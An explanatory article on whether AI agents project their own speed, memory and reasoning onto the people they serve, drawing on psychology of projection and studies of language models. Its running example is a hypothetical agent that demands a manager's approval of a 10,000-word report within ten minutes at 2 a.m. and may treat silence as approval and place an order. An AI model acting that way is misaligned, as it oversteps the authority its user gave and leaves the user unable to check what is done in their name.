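# AI agents projecting their own capacities onto the humans they act for

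## How AI agents differ from people in speed, memory, attention and stamina

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through many steps toward a goal someone has given it. Agents now write code, run searches, draft reports and handle correspondence, and some assign work to people. They write many times faster than people read, can consult hundreds of thousands of words at once, and don't get tired. Their users have different capacities. A capacity is how much a person or system can do in a given time or before failing, such as reading speed or hours awake. An agent that plans as though its user could keep up with it will set deadlines people can't meet and send more text than they can check. Psychologists have long studied how people make a similar mistake, judging what others know or can do by starting from themselves, but the question of whether AI agents make it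 too is newer.

For example, a manager might ask an agent one evening for a report comparing possible suppliers, then go to bed. By 2 a.m. the agent has searched, taken notes and written 10,000 words. It sends the report to the manager and asks for approval within ten minutes so that the order can go out. The report may well be excellent, but the manager is asleep, and could not read it in ten minutes even if awake.

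### Agents, tokens, context windows and user models

The OECD explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. It reserves the term "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a job and run for long periods with little supervision. Because agents can act through tools, their mistaken assumptions about a user can lead to a meeting at an impossible hour or an order that nobody checked, whereas a chatbot's lead to a poor answer.

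Language models read and write in tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough estimate of three-quarters of an English word per token. The manager's report is therefore about 13,300 tokens, though the count varies because different models split the same text differently. Many models also produce reasoning tokens, in which they work toward an answer before giving it. OpenAI bills these as output, but they aren't part of the visible answer, so a model can write a great deal before giving a short reply.

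The context window is all the text a model can consult while it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* likens it to working memory. The window holds the user's messages, the developer's standing instructions, any documents, the results of the agent's searches and the agent's own reasoning. Any other information the model uses comes from its training, which ended before the task began. The leading Claude models have context windows of up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's user lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

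A user model is an agent's working picture of what a person knows, wants and can do. Some of it may be written down, such as a saved note that the manager likes short summaries. Much of it is implicit and shows only in the agent's behaviour, as when the agent sets a ten-minute deadline on the assumption that the person is awake. *STALE* (2026), a paper on whether agents can tell when their memories are out of date, uses the term "user state" for the hidden, changing attributes that shape how a person behaves in the exchange, such as current goals, emotions and attention. The user model is distinct from this state, because the agent has only messages that partly reflect it.

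*Know You Before You Speak* (2026), on personalising long conversations, puts the same idea in symbols. At turn *t* the user is in some true state *s*ₜ, and two probability models connect that state to the conversation:

- *p*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁), the transition model, describes how the state changes from one turn to the next, given the system's last action *a*ₜ₋₁.
- *p*(*o*ₜ | *s*ₜ), the observation model, describes how a state comes out as a message *o*ₜ.

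An agent has to infer a person's state from their messages. If a manager was going to bed at 10 p.m. and has sent nothing since, then at 2 a.m. the agent can use only its transition model, which predicts how the person's state changes over time, to estimate what the manager is probably doing. The transition model also accounts for the effects of the agent's own actions. For example, a 10,000-word report at the end of a long day leaves its reader more tired than a one-page summary would.

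### The gaps in figures

The human figures in the table below come from psychology. The figure for reading speed is from Brysbaert and Vantieghem's *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* (2023), the one for working memory is from *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), and the one for attention is from *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the field by Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues. The AI writing speeds are for three leading models of autumn 2026 (Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) and come from the *LLM Leaderboard*, where Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, compares more than 250 models.

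| Capacity | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Read silently at about 240 words a minute, per Brysbaert and Vantieghem | Write 58 to 97 tokens a second, roughly 2,600 to 4,400 words a minute, per Artificial Analysis |
| Working memory | About four chunks, per *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* | Up to 1 million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, per Anthropic |
| Sustained attention | Steep drop in detection in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch, per Hemmerich and colleagues | No tiring with the hours, but recall worsens as the context window fills, per Anthropic |
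| Sleep | Needed daily; going without seems to worsen lapses of attention, per Hemmerich and colleagues | None needed |

Take 80 tokens a second as a typical writing speed. For the manager's report the sums are then:

- Writing: 10,000 words ÷ 0.75 ≈ 13,300 tokens, and 13,300 ÷ 80 ≈ 166 seconds, just under 3 minutes.
- Reading: 10,000 words ÷ 240 ≈ 42 minutes.

Each minute an agent spends writing produces about fifteen minutes of reading for a person. An average reader would get through 2,400 words, about a quarter of the report, in the ten minutes before the deadline. The manager would have to read 1,000 words a minute to finish all 10,000 words in that time. Brysbaert and Vantieghem timed 94 adults, nearly all of them students or people with a higher education. The fastest read 878 words a minute and would need more than eleven minutes for the report, while the slowest read 129 and would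 need well over an hour.

Reading speed also depends on the text and the reader's purpose. *The Myth of Normal Reading* cites average rates of about 212 words a minute on the Michigan Speed of Reading Test, 250 on the Nelson-Denny and 300 on the Chapman-Cook. At those speeds the report takes 47, 40 and 33 minutes to read. But the agent has asked the manager to approve the report, which takes more than reading it. Brysbaert and Vantieghem's participants read passages of about 150 words, at the difficulty of a newspaper article, the way they normally would, whereas a manager about to commit money would want to open some of the sources and redo some of the sums. The manager could skim the report instead, but would then be approving pages that nobody has read.

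The agent's three minutes cover only the output of the finished text. Searching and reasoning are extra and can take much longer. Artificial Analysis also lists the delay before a model's first output token, which for GPT-6 Astra is about 4 seconds at medium effort and 237 at maximum. For Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort it is 644 seconds, which is longer than the ten minutes the manager gets. The fastest system on the list, Celeris-1, writes 1,663 tokens a second and would produce the report in eight seconds. Claude Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that runs at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for double the price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. At the normal price of $40 per million output tokens, the text of the report costs about 53 cents. An agent therefore has little reason to write less to save time or money.

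The memory row compares two rather different things, chunks in a person's working memory and text in a model's context window. A chunk is a group of items that a person holds in mind as one unit, such as the letters of a familiar acronym. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* treats the better-known figure of seven, from a 1956 article by George Miller, as a rough estimate. The limit averages about four chunks when people can't rehearse the items or merge them into larger units. A context window holds text word for word. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) found that on one classic test people could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated all twenty. A manager reading a report also has long-term memory and can turn back to page 5 at any time. But turning back takes minutes that the reading speed doesn't include, and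 a reader with no particular reason to do so may miss that page 5 contradicts page 30. The agent has both pages in its window. A person would need 52 hours to read a full window of 750,000 words.

Research on sustained attention goes back to 1943, when the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Norman Mackworth had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, a study of how to detect such lapses from brain recordings, puts the typical decline within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15.

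A manager checking a good report for its few errors is doing something a bit like Mackworth's task, because the errors are rare. But Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that rest breaks and control over one's own pace both help, and the manager has both. They also mention a study of people inspecting mammograms, where the stakes are high and accuracy did not fall with time. The steep early drop describes group averages better than individuals, and one critic holds that the laboratory set-up produces it. So a careful manager may well stay careful for 42 minutes. It would still be rash for an agent to count on the last page getting the same scrutiny as the first, especially at 2 a.m. The same review links lack of sleep to a sharper decline and notes that attention can vary with the time of day, so if the message woke the manager, the approval would probably be less reliable than one given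 after breakfast.

### Where people have the advantage

Agents also forget, in a way that people mostly don't. Once text has left the context window, the model can no longer consult it. Some chat applications drop the oldest messages first. For long jobs, Anthropic recommends compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and the summary replaces the original. Anthropic warns in a lesson for users that compaction may lose details. If the manager wrote "I'm offline until seven" at nine in the evening and the summary leaves that out, the agent is in the same position as if the manager had never written it. A human assistant might forget the exact hour, but would be unlikely to forget that the manager was offline. Developers can reduce the problem by having the agent write notes that the software loads into later conversations, but this helps only if the agent recorded the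 relevant detail.

The more tokens there are in a model's context window, the less accurately it retrieves any one of them, an effect Anthropic's engineers call context rot. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) points out that an agent may therefore get less and less out of its context long before it reaches the limit. This decline is the closest thing agents have to fatigue, but it grows with the amount of text rather than the hours worked, and rest doesn't reverse it. Anthropic automatically provides a running count of the remaining space to only two older Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

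Agents often have no clock, and without one they judge poorly how much time has passed. They also can't see the person they work for, whereas a colleague in the same office would notice a yawn, an empty chair or a bad mood without being told. *STALE* contrasts continuous sensing with dialogue, in which people write to a model only now and then, about only part of their lives, and according to what they want at that moment. The agent's evidence about the person it works for stops with that person's last message.

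That excuses some mistakes but not all of them. An agent can't find out on its own that a particular manager slept badly or has a sick child at home. But language models learn plenty about people in general from their training, enough for an agent to work out that 10,000 words take longer than ten minutes to read. If it has access to a clock, it can also work out that a person who said goodnight at ten is probably asleep at two.

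Whether agents overlook these gaps when they plan, write and delegate is therefore an open question that needs experiments. If they do, it will be harder to find out why. The manager would receive the same message whether the agent had assumed that people read as fast as it does, picked up "please approve within ten minutes" from office emails in its training data, or not estimated reading time at all.

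## What counts as projecting a capacity onto someone

An agent projects a capacity onto a person when it estimates what the person can do by starting from what it can do itself, and then corrects too little for the difference. For example, an agent projects its own speed if it gives a manager ten minutes to approve a 10,000-word report because it could check the report in two and has added a margin for a slower reader. An agent can also overestimate a person without projecting. If it had chosen ten minutes because it had read that executives only skim, it would have made a mistake about executives.

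Psychologists and economists who study projection in humans have focused mainly on knowledge, tastes and bodily states. The concept of capacity projection extends their work to what people can do.

### How people judge others by themselves

Adults know that other people see things differently, but *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) argues that they still start from their own view. They adjust it a little, ask themselves whether the other person might plausibly see things that way, and adjust again if the answer is no. Because they stop at the first plausible view, they usually adjust too little.

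In one study, 96 University of Chicago students read twelve short stories about a man called Tom, and after each one heard a message he had left on a friend's answering machine. In one message, Tom raves about a comedian. Some students had read that Tom loved the show and others that he hated it, so they knew whether the praise was sincere or sarcastic. The friend didn't know, and the students had to predict how the friend would take it. Students who could take their time expected the friend to hear sarcasm in 50% of the messages that followed a bad experience and 45% of those that followed a good one, not a significant difference. Students with three seconds to answer expected 66% and 28%, respectively.

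Offering a prize for accuracy also reduced projection. In a taste test, students who knew which cup held Coke and which held Pepsi guessed, on average, that 64.8% of uninformed tasters could tell them apart. The average guess fell to 54.4% when the best guess would win a $50 gift certificate. In a pilot test, about half of the uninformed tasters had told the drinks apart.

The curse of knowledge is the tendency to overestimate how far others know what you know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) tested whether incentives, feedback and trading would correct it. First, 51 students at the Wharton business school predicted the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from an investment report. Two months later, other Wharton students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added. In two markets of nine traders each, they bought and sold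 assets that paid out the first group's average prediction, so they could lose money if the actual earnings influenced their estimates of that prediction.

Prices settled between the first group's average and the actual earnings. Another 32 business students in Chicago guessed the average without trading. Their guesses leaned toward the actual earnings about twice as much as the traders' did, and telling 13 of them the right answer after every guess made no difference. Camerer and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a report on the company Diamond Shamrock, which mentioned that an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share. Earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66. To someone who knows about the rise, the 30 cents looks like a clue that any reader would have used.

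Bodily states come closer to capacities. For *Social projection of transient drive states* (2003), Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people at a campus gym, either just before or just after they exercised, to read about three hikers lost without food or water. Of those surveyed before exercise, 57% thought thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger, compared with 88% of those surveyed after. In *Projection of visceral needs* (2017), Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer found that people project thirst more when they haven't been able to quench it.

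*Changing Places* (2013), a review of this research by Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, divides the judgement into two steps. People first imagine how they would react in the other person's situation, and then adjust for differences between themselves and that person. In the gym study, exercise changed people's answers about the hikers only by changing what they predicted for themselves. So people can go wrong at the first step, by misjudging how they themselves would feel if they were thirsty or tired. A language model has never been thirsty or tired, and could take that step only with the help of what people have written.

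People also make this error about themselves. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) models people who exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones, and who can end up saving less than they planned. *Information Projection* (Madarász, 2012) offers a similar model of people who exaggerate how much others share their information. Humans also project onto AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) found that people expect AI to struggle with whatever humans find difficult.

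### A formula for the size of the error

Camerer and colleagues wrote the curse of knowledge as a weighted average. A forecaster who knows the actual earnings has to predict what people without that knowledge would say:

prediction = (1 − ω) × the uninformed forecast + ω × the informed forecast

At ω = 0 the forecaster ignores the extra information, which is correct. At ω = 1 the forecaster assumes that everyone has it. Putting capacities in place of forecasts, and writing α for the weight, gives a measure for agents:

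estimate = (1 − α) × the person's capacity + α × the agent's own

Suppose the manager needs 40 minutes to check the supplier report, the agent could check it in 2, and the agent allows 10. With capacity measured as minutes needed for the job:

- 10 = (1 − α) × 40 + α × 2
- 38α = 30
- α ≈ 0.79

The agent has covered only 8 of the 38 minutes that separate its own time from the manager's.

The value of α depends on the unit. The same three figures, as reading speeds for a 10,000-word report, are 250 words a minute for the manager, 5,000 for the agent and 1,000 for the deadline, which makes α 750 ÷ 4,750, or about 0.16. α changes with the unit, for the same behaviour, because an average of two speeds doesn't correspond to an average of two times. Anyone comparing agents by α would have to fix the unit beforehand. Minutes are the natural choice for deadlines, because the agent sets them in minutes.

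A high α doesn't show that the agent projected anything, either. Any deadline between 2 and 40 minutes gives an α between 0 and 1, even one the agent copied from an old email. A single deadline shows how far the estimate lies from the truth in the agent's direction, but not how the agent arrived at it.

A weighted average describes people's estimates fairly well, but Epley and colleagues doubt that people actually compute one. In their last study, Harvard students knew whether the writer of an ambiguous email was being sincere. Some estimated what percentage of uninformed readers would take the email as sincere, while others gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible. A weighted average should land near the middle of that range. When the email was sarcastic, students without a time limit gave an average estimate of 60.8%, in a range from 59.3% to 73.2%. When it was sincere,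 their average estimate was 78.1%, in a range from 64.1% to 78.3%. Both estimates were near the end of the range closest to what the students knew, as one would expect if people stop at the first plausible answer.

### Four premises and the objections to them

The charge that an agent has harmed someone by capacity projection rests on four premises. In the manager's case they are:

1. The agent has a capacity that the manager lacks, because it can check 10,000 words in two minutes.
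2. The agent's plan requires the manager to have that capacity, or something close to it.
3. The plan requires this because the agent took itself as the guide to the manager.
4. The manager bears the cost.

The gap in capacity is usually the easiest to establish, but it can be smaller than it looks. A manager who has a second AI model to check the sums and open the sources doesn't have to do everything at reading speed, so the manager's capacity should be measured with those tools included. The agent's own capacity also varies. Claude Opus 5.5 has a long delay at maximum effort, and an agent that judged people by that delay might be quite patient with them.

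Whether the plan requires the capacity depends on what happens if the manager is slow. If the order waits until morning, the agent only preferred a reply within ten minutes, and the plan works at human speed. If the agent treats silence as approval and places the order, or drops the supplier, the plan requires the manager to finish reading in time. Similarly, a 10,000-word report requires little of the manager if they only have to look up one price, but a lot if they have to vouch for every page.

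The manager may still save time overall, since researching suppliers by hand could take days and checking the report takes 40 minutes. That is a good reason to use the agent, but it doesn't excuse the deadline, since the manager could have had the same report with a sensible deadline. A better objection is that projection sometimes helps the other party. Camerer and colleagues give the example of someone selling a faulty product who overestimates how much buyers know about the fault and lowers the price. An agent that overrates its reader might likewise leave out a patronising explanation. So anyone who claims that projection caused harm has to show the harm separately.

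Some of the harm could be to a person's reputation. Madarász describes evaluators who learn the facts after an expert has made a decision and then exaggerate how much the expert could have known. As a result, they underrate experts on average. An agent that reviews employees' work might similarly overestimate their memory or attention. It could, for instance, mark someone down for missing a contradiction between two distant pages of a report.

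### Three other explanations for the same deadline

It is hardest to show that the agent judged the manager's capacities by its own, because at least three other explanations predict the same behavior. The agent may lack information about the manager, its training or instructions may give it an objective that ignores the burden on people, or it may have forgotten an instruction. The last column of the table uses the formula with α = 0.79.

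| Explanation | What happened | What would put it right | Deadline if the agent needed 20 minutes instead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity projection | The agent started from its own two minutes and added too little | A bigger correction, or a different starting point | About 24 minutes |
| Missing information | The agent had no clock and didn't know how fast the manager reads | The missing facts | 10 minutes |
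| An objective that ignores human cost | The agent gained from a quick order and lost nothing by rushing the manager | A charge for the manager's time | 10 minutes |
| A forgotten instruction | The manager had asked for an hour with every document, and a summary of the conversation left that out | The instruction, restored | 10 minutes |

An investigator with access to the agent's records could rule out some of these explanations. If the request for an hour is still in the context window, the agent hasn't lost it, though it may have overlooked it. If the records include the time of day and the manager's usual reading speed, the agent didn't lack those facts. Asking the agent how long the manager will need can help show whether its objective explains the plan. If it answers "about 40 minutes" and then allows ten, it has an accurate estimate and isn't acting on it. But a model's answer may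 not reflect whatever drove its plan.

The explanations can also be true together. An agent that knows nothing about the manager might fill that gap by projecting its own capacities onto them. Between people, this is often reasonable. Van Boven and colleagues note that one's own reactions can be informative about others in a similar situation, and someone who needs 40 minutes for a report can sensibly guess that a colleague will need about as long. But the two minutes an agent needs are very weak evidence of how long a person will take.

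Incentives and projection can combine in a similar way. The students in the cola experiment corrected their estimates further when they were rewarded for accuracy. If an agent gains nothing by estimating the manager's time correctly, it might start from its own speed and not correct for the difference. An investigator who found only the faulty objective would then miss the projection, which is also part of the cause.

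### A test that would separate them

The last column of the table suggests an experiment. Give an agent the same file about the manager each time, with the same task and instructions, and change only the agent's own capacity. Then see whether its estimate of the manager moves. For an agent that needs 20 minutes instead of 2, the formula gives:

(1 − 0.79) × 40 + 0.79 × 20 ≈ 24 minutes

If the estimate stays at ten, the agent probably wasn't basing it on its own speed. The experimenter should both ask for the estimate and let the agent set the deadline, because an agent with a bad objective could change one without the other.

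An agent without a clock may not notice that the server has slowed down, so the experimenter would probably have to tell it. But a number in the prompt, such as "20 minutes", may pull the agent's estimate toward it no matter what the number refers to. Epley and colleagues point out that anchors an experimenter supplies mostly work differently from starting points people supply for themselves. A control group should therefore see the same "20 minutes" attached to something irrelevant, such as how long the office printer takes.

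The agent also has to know that its slowness has a cause unrelated to the report, such as a busy server. Otherwise it could reasonably infer that the report is difficult and that the manager will need longer too.

Another problem follows from the idea that people stop at the first plausible answer. An agent that did the same might arrive at ten minutes whether it started from two or from five, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the agent's own speed played no part. A condition in which the agent is slower than the manager, taking perhaps two hours, would help reveal the effect, because an agent that starts there and works downward should stop at the top of the plausible range.

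Economists have run a version of this test on how people judge each other's stamina. In *Failures in Forecasting* (2023), Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch had workers do some rounds of a tedious task and then state how willing they were to continue. Some had done few rounds and were fairly fresh, while others had done more and were tired. A separate group, who had also worked on the task, then guessed how willing the workers were. These predictors were accurate on the whole when they were as fresh or as tired as the workers they were judging. Fresh predictors substantially overestimated how willing tired workers were to continue, and tired predictors underestimated how willing fresh workers were.

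This is good evidence of projection in people because the errors reversed when the predictors themselves were tired, which missing information about the workers would not explain. An AI agent never tires, so it resembles the fresh predictors, but nobody can put it in the tired condition to look for the reversal. An agent's speed and memory would be easier to vary.

The nearest experiment on language models concerns preferences. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models negotiate 160 deals, such as a job offer, over five issues. Each side had a private table showing how many points each issue was worth to it. The researchers then gave the transcripts to a model that had taken no part, along with a points table of its own, and asked it what one of the negotiators cared about most. They used the same transcript in two conditions, one where the reader's table matched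 that negotiator's weights and one where it conflicted with them.

The model named the negotiator's top priority correctly in 66.6% of cases with the matching table and 51.6% with the opposed one, a difference of 15.0 percentage points (95% interval 10.9 to 19.1). If it had relied only on the transcript, it would have given the same answer with both tables. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior didn't change it. Li and colleagues conclude that the model relies on its own preferences when the evidence doesn't settle the answer.

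That is the right design, and it makes projection by language models more credible. But the matching table also put the correct answer in front of the reader, which might have copied it from the page without treating it as its own. None of the study's nine conditions gave the reader the same table with a stranger's name on it, which would have shown which explanation was right. All the answers came from one model. An experimenter also gives a model a points table for a single task, whereas speed and memory are features of the system itself. No one seems to have published the equivalent experiment on an AI agent's speed, memory or stamina.

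### Whether training on human writing prevents it

One reason to expect such an experiment to find nothing is that language models learn from text full of working hours, missed deadlines and complaints about long reports, with no comparable amount of writing about what it is like to read a report in two minutes. If a model has any default assumption about how long work takes, it should be a human one. The model might even assume that it works as slowly as a human, in which case judging the manager's capacity by its own would do the manager no harm.

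Psychological research gives this objection some support. Epley and colleagues expect people to use themselves as a starting point only when that seems reasonable. They suggest that a logger who wants to know what an environmentalist thinks will instead draw on a general picture of environmentalists. O'Brien and Ellsworth tested a limit of this kind in *More Than Skin Deep* (2012). People standing outside in winter overestimated how much the cold would bother someone else, and people who had eaten salty snacks without water did the same with thirst. Both effects disappeared when the other person held opposing political views. If a political difference can stop people from projecting, the larger difference between a language model and a human ought to stop it too.

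Other results, however, suggest that an obvious difference doesn't always stop people from using themselves as the model. Van Boven and colleagues asked 139 students to imagine the feelings of either a man with testicular cancer or a woman whose son nearly died at birth. The students then rated how far they had put themselves in that person's place, on a scale from −3 to +3. Women averaged 1.27 for the man with cancer, and men averaged 0.98 for the woman in labour, although neither group could ever go through what they were imagining. These ratings are people's reports of their own thinking, so O'Brien and Ellsworth's measurements deserve more weight.

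The objection's larger weakness is that it treats knowing about human limits as the same thing as applying that knowledge. Epley's hurried students knew that Tom's friend hadn't heard the story, and Camerer's traders knew that the first group hadn't seen the earnings. An agent ordering supplies may know accurately how fast people read and never apply it to the deadline.

Human writing also offers little guidance on some of the situations that agents create. An office worker who asks a colleague to approve something within ten minutes has usually sent only a page or two, because nobody could write 10,000 words in an evening. The request was reasonable when both people worked at roughly the same pace. An agent that copies the phrase when sending a manager a much longer document makes an impossible demand without considering its own speed. It would set the same deadline if it worked faster or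 slower, so the test correctly finds no projection, even though the manager can't meet the deadline.

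## Whether models expect people to know and reason as they do

Suppose the agent learns, while the manager is asleep, that the cheapest supplier's price leaves out shipping. If it forgets that the manager doesn't know this, it might recommend a more expensive supplier without explaining why. Even if it mentions shipping, it might put the price on page 5 and the shipping cost on page 30, and expect the manager to add them up. To avoid these mistakes, the agent has to keep track of what the manager has seen and have a realistic idea of how people reason, including the errors they make. Recent language models are very good at tracking who knows what, at least in short written stories. They are worse at predicting how people will reason, and the evidence so far suggests that they usually expect too much of them.

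### Stories about false beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, know or want when their state of mind differs from one's own. Psychologists test it in children with the false-belief task. A character puts an object in one container and leaves the room, someone moves the object, and the child has to say where the character will look for it when they return. A child who names the object's real location is answering from their own knowledge. This bias, called the curse of knowledge, is subtler in adults, but Birch and Bloom found in 2007 that it shows up when adults have to give the chance that the character will look in each container as a percentage.

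In *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, Yongsatianchot (2026) gave three OpenAI models a version of Birch and Bloom's task. Alice puts her violin in a blue container, the leftmost of four, and goes out to play. Her sister moves the violin to another container and then rearranges the containers. The model must estimate the percent chance that Alice will look first in each one. The prompts varied what the model was told about the violin's new location, while Alice's belief stayed the same. Some said only that the violin went into another container. Others named the red container, which ended up where the blue one had stood, or the purple one, which ended up elsewhere.

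In the original experiment, adults who knew which container held the violin rated that container 11 percentage points more likely. There was a further 15-point effect when it was also a sensible place to look. GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100% in every condition, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. A model that started from its own knowledge and corrected too little would have put some probability on the container where it knew the violin was. GPT-5 put none there, so the formula for projection gives an α of 0.

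The older models did badly, but their errors don't match what projection predicts. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container a probability of only 12% to 35% and spread the rest over the other containers, as if it had been asked where the violin might be. GPT-4o gave the blue container 43% when the prompt didn't reveal the violin's location and about 77% when it did, whereas the curse of knowledge would have lowered the figure when the location was revealed.

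This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that models assume everyone knows what they know. But the story spells out who was in the room and when, so the model doesn't have to guess at missing facts. In the negotiation study by Li and colleagues, a model's own points table did sway its reading of someone else's priorities, but the transcript often left those priorities unclear. Models may well track what people know correctly when the text makes it clear, and assume others are like them when it doesn't. The agent's records show that the manager hasn't opened the shipping quote, but not whether the manager has learned from twenty years in the trade that this supplier always charges extra.

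### Scenes from the other side

In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether 103 models that take images as well as text could set aside the camera's view and work out what another viewer would see. Each picture shows a plush monkey on the far side of a card printed with characters such as "81". The model has to choose what the monkey sees from four options: "18", which counts as correct, "81", the camera's view, and two distractors.

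The models averaged 9.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 33.9%. They gave the camera's view in 75.9% of all answers, which accounts for about 83% of the wrong ones.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues gave 24 of the models the parts of the task separately, with the same pictures:

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recognise that the monkey's view differs from the camera's | 90.4% |
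| Rotate the characters, with no monkey involved | 26.1% |
| Say what the monkey sees | 10.3% |

So the models mostly recognised that the monkey saw something different, but couldn't work out what, and answered with what the camera showed. Models that were better at rotation also did better on the full task (a correlation of 0.75), while recognising the difference in views had almost no correlation with performance on it (0.01). Poor rotation doesn't fully explain the errors, though. Qwen2.5-VL-72B always recognised the difference and rotated correctly 50.5% of the time, but it was right about what the monkey saw only 33.9% of the time.

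This looks more like projection than anything in the violin experiment, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the models were open ones with at most 90 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), not the leading commercial systems. Second, the task is a little odd. Turning the characters upside down gives the view of someone across a table from a card lying flat, but Wang and colleagues describe an upright card with the monkey behind it. A viewer there would see a blank back, or mirror writing if the card were thin. Some models may have chosen "81" because none of the options made sense.

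### Predicting what people will choose

Models and people differ in how they reason about risk. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people. In one game, players could see how many of ten boxes were red and how many were blue, and bet on the colour of the box that hid a coin. The models nearly always picked the more common colour, but people often didn't, especially when the split was as close as six to four.

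*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025) is the main study of whether models allow for this difference when they predict people, and it used models from 2024. Liu, Geng and colleagues took 9,831 choices between two gambles from a large psychological dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. They asked five models which gamble a person would choose, and separately asked four of the models to choose for themselves. They compared the answers with a simple rule of rational choice, which is to take the gamble with the higher expected value (the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability).

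The table gives the correlations for models that reasoned step by step before answering. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Its predictions of people and the expected-value rule | Its own choices and the expected-value rule | Its predictions and what people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | Not tested | 0.58 |
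| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

People's actual choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48, so every model expected people to be more rational than they were. The more capable models generally overestimated people's rationality by more.

Here is how such a prediction goes wrong. Suppose one supplier will certainly save the manager $5,000, while another offers an even chance of saving $12,000 or nothing:

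- Certain saving: 1 × $5,000 = $5,000
- Risky saving: 0.5 × $12,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $6,000

A model that follows expected value predicts that every manager will take the risk. People tend to avoid risk when they have a moderate or large chance of a gain, so many managers would take the $5,000. If 40 of 100 managers took the risk, the prediction would be off by 60 percentage points, a squared error of 0.36 (0.6²). Over the real gambles, GPT-4o's average squared error was 0.16, a typical miss of about 40 points.

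Part of that miss arises because a model that has to name one gamble can't express that people are divided. Even the better guess about the managers, that they will play safe, would be off by 40 points. But when Liu and colleagues asked for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, GPT-4o's typical miss was still about 36 points, and its answers still had a correlation of 0.85 with the expected-value rule.

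### Why the predictions are too rational

GPT-4o's predictions of people's choices followed expected value about as closely as its own choices did, so they made hardly any allowance for human error. This could be projection, or the model could be working out the better bet whenever it meets a gamble and giving that as the answer to any question about it. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and expected value fell to 0.28, well below the figure for people. The overestimate of human rationality therefore seems to come from doing the calculation, not from a settled belief that people are rational.

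The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. It described a person choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to asking for a calculation. GPT-4o could adjust its predictions to suit the chooser described. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict a monkey's choices, its answers followed expected value less closely. Those answers also matched real human choices better (0.63) than its predictions for men and women of various ages did (0.53 to 0.55).

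Another possibility is that the models learned the assumption from people, who also overestimate each other. Liu and colleagues tested this with a task in which someone picks one bag of sweets over others, and an observer judges how strongly the choice shows a liking for a particular sweet. Human observers reason as though the person had weighed every bag carefully. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking. If the manager picked the first supplier on a long list without reading the rest, an agent that interprets choices this way would mistake the pick for a considered preference.

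An agent with this fault would be copying a mistake people make about each other, rather than projecting its own abilities onto them. Retraining it on what people do, instead of what they expect of each other, might then help. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies could train separate models, one to meet people's expectations and one to simulate their behaviour.

### Newer models

A direct rerun of the gambles on models from 2026 seems to be missing, but Yongsatianchot's violin study includes a smaller test of the same kind. Yongsatianchot asked the models to predict how the average human participant would answer the question about Alice. GPT-5 expected people to give the blue container 80% to 85%, whereas they had actually given it 59% to 71%. GPT-5's own answer was 100%. With the midpoints of the two ranges, the projection formula gives:

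- 82.5 = (1 − α) × 65 + α × 100
- 35α = 17.5
- α = 0.5

GPT-5 therefore allowed for about half of the difference between itself and the participants. It showed no curse of knowledge about Alice, but it overestimated how well the participants would reason about her. Yongsatianchot warns of this mismatch, saying that a system that assumes people are perfectly rational may fail when they show their usual biases.

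However, GPT-5's written reasoning suggests a different source for the number. In 46% to 62% of its reasoning traces, GPT-5 mentioned research findings, such as that 80% to 90% of people choose the original container. Those studies typically used two containers, and the task is harder with four. If the traces fairly reflect how GPT-5 reached its answer, it was misapplying a fact about people rather than assuming they reason as it does. It mentioned the real cause, that participants' own knowledge gets in the way, in only 15% to 21% of the traces.

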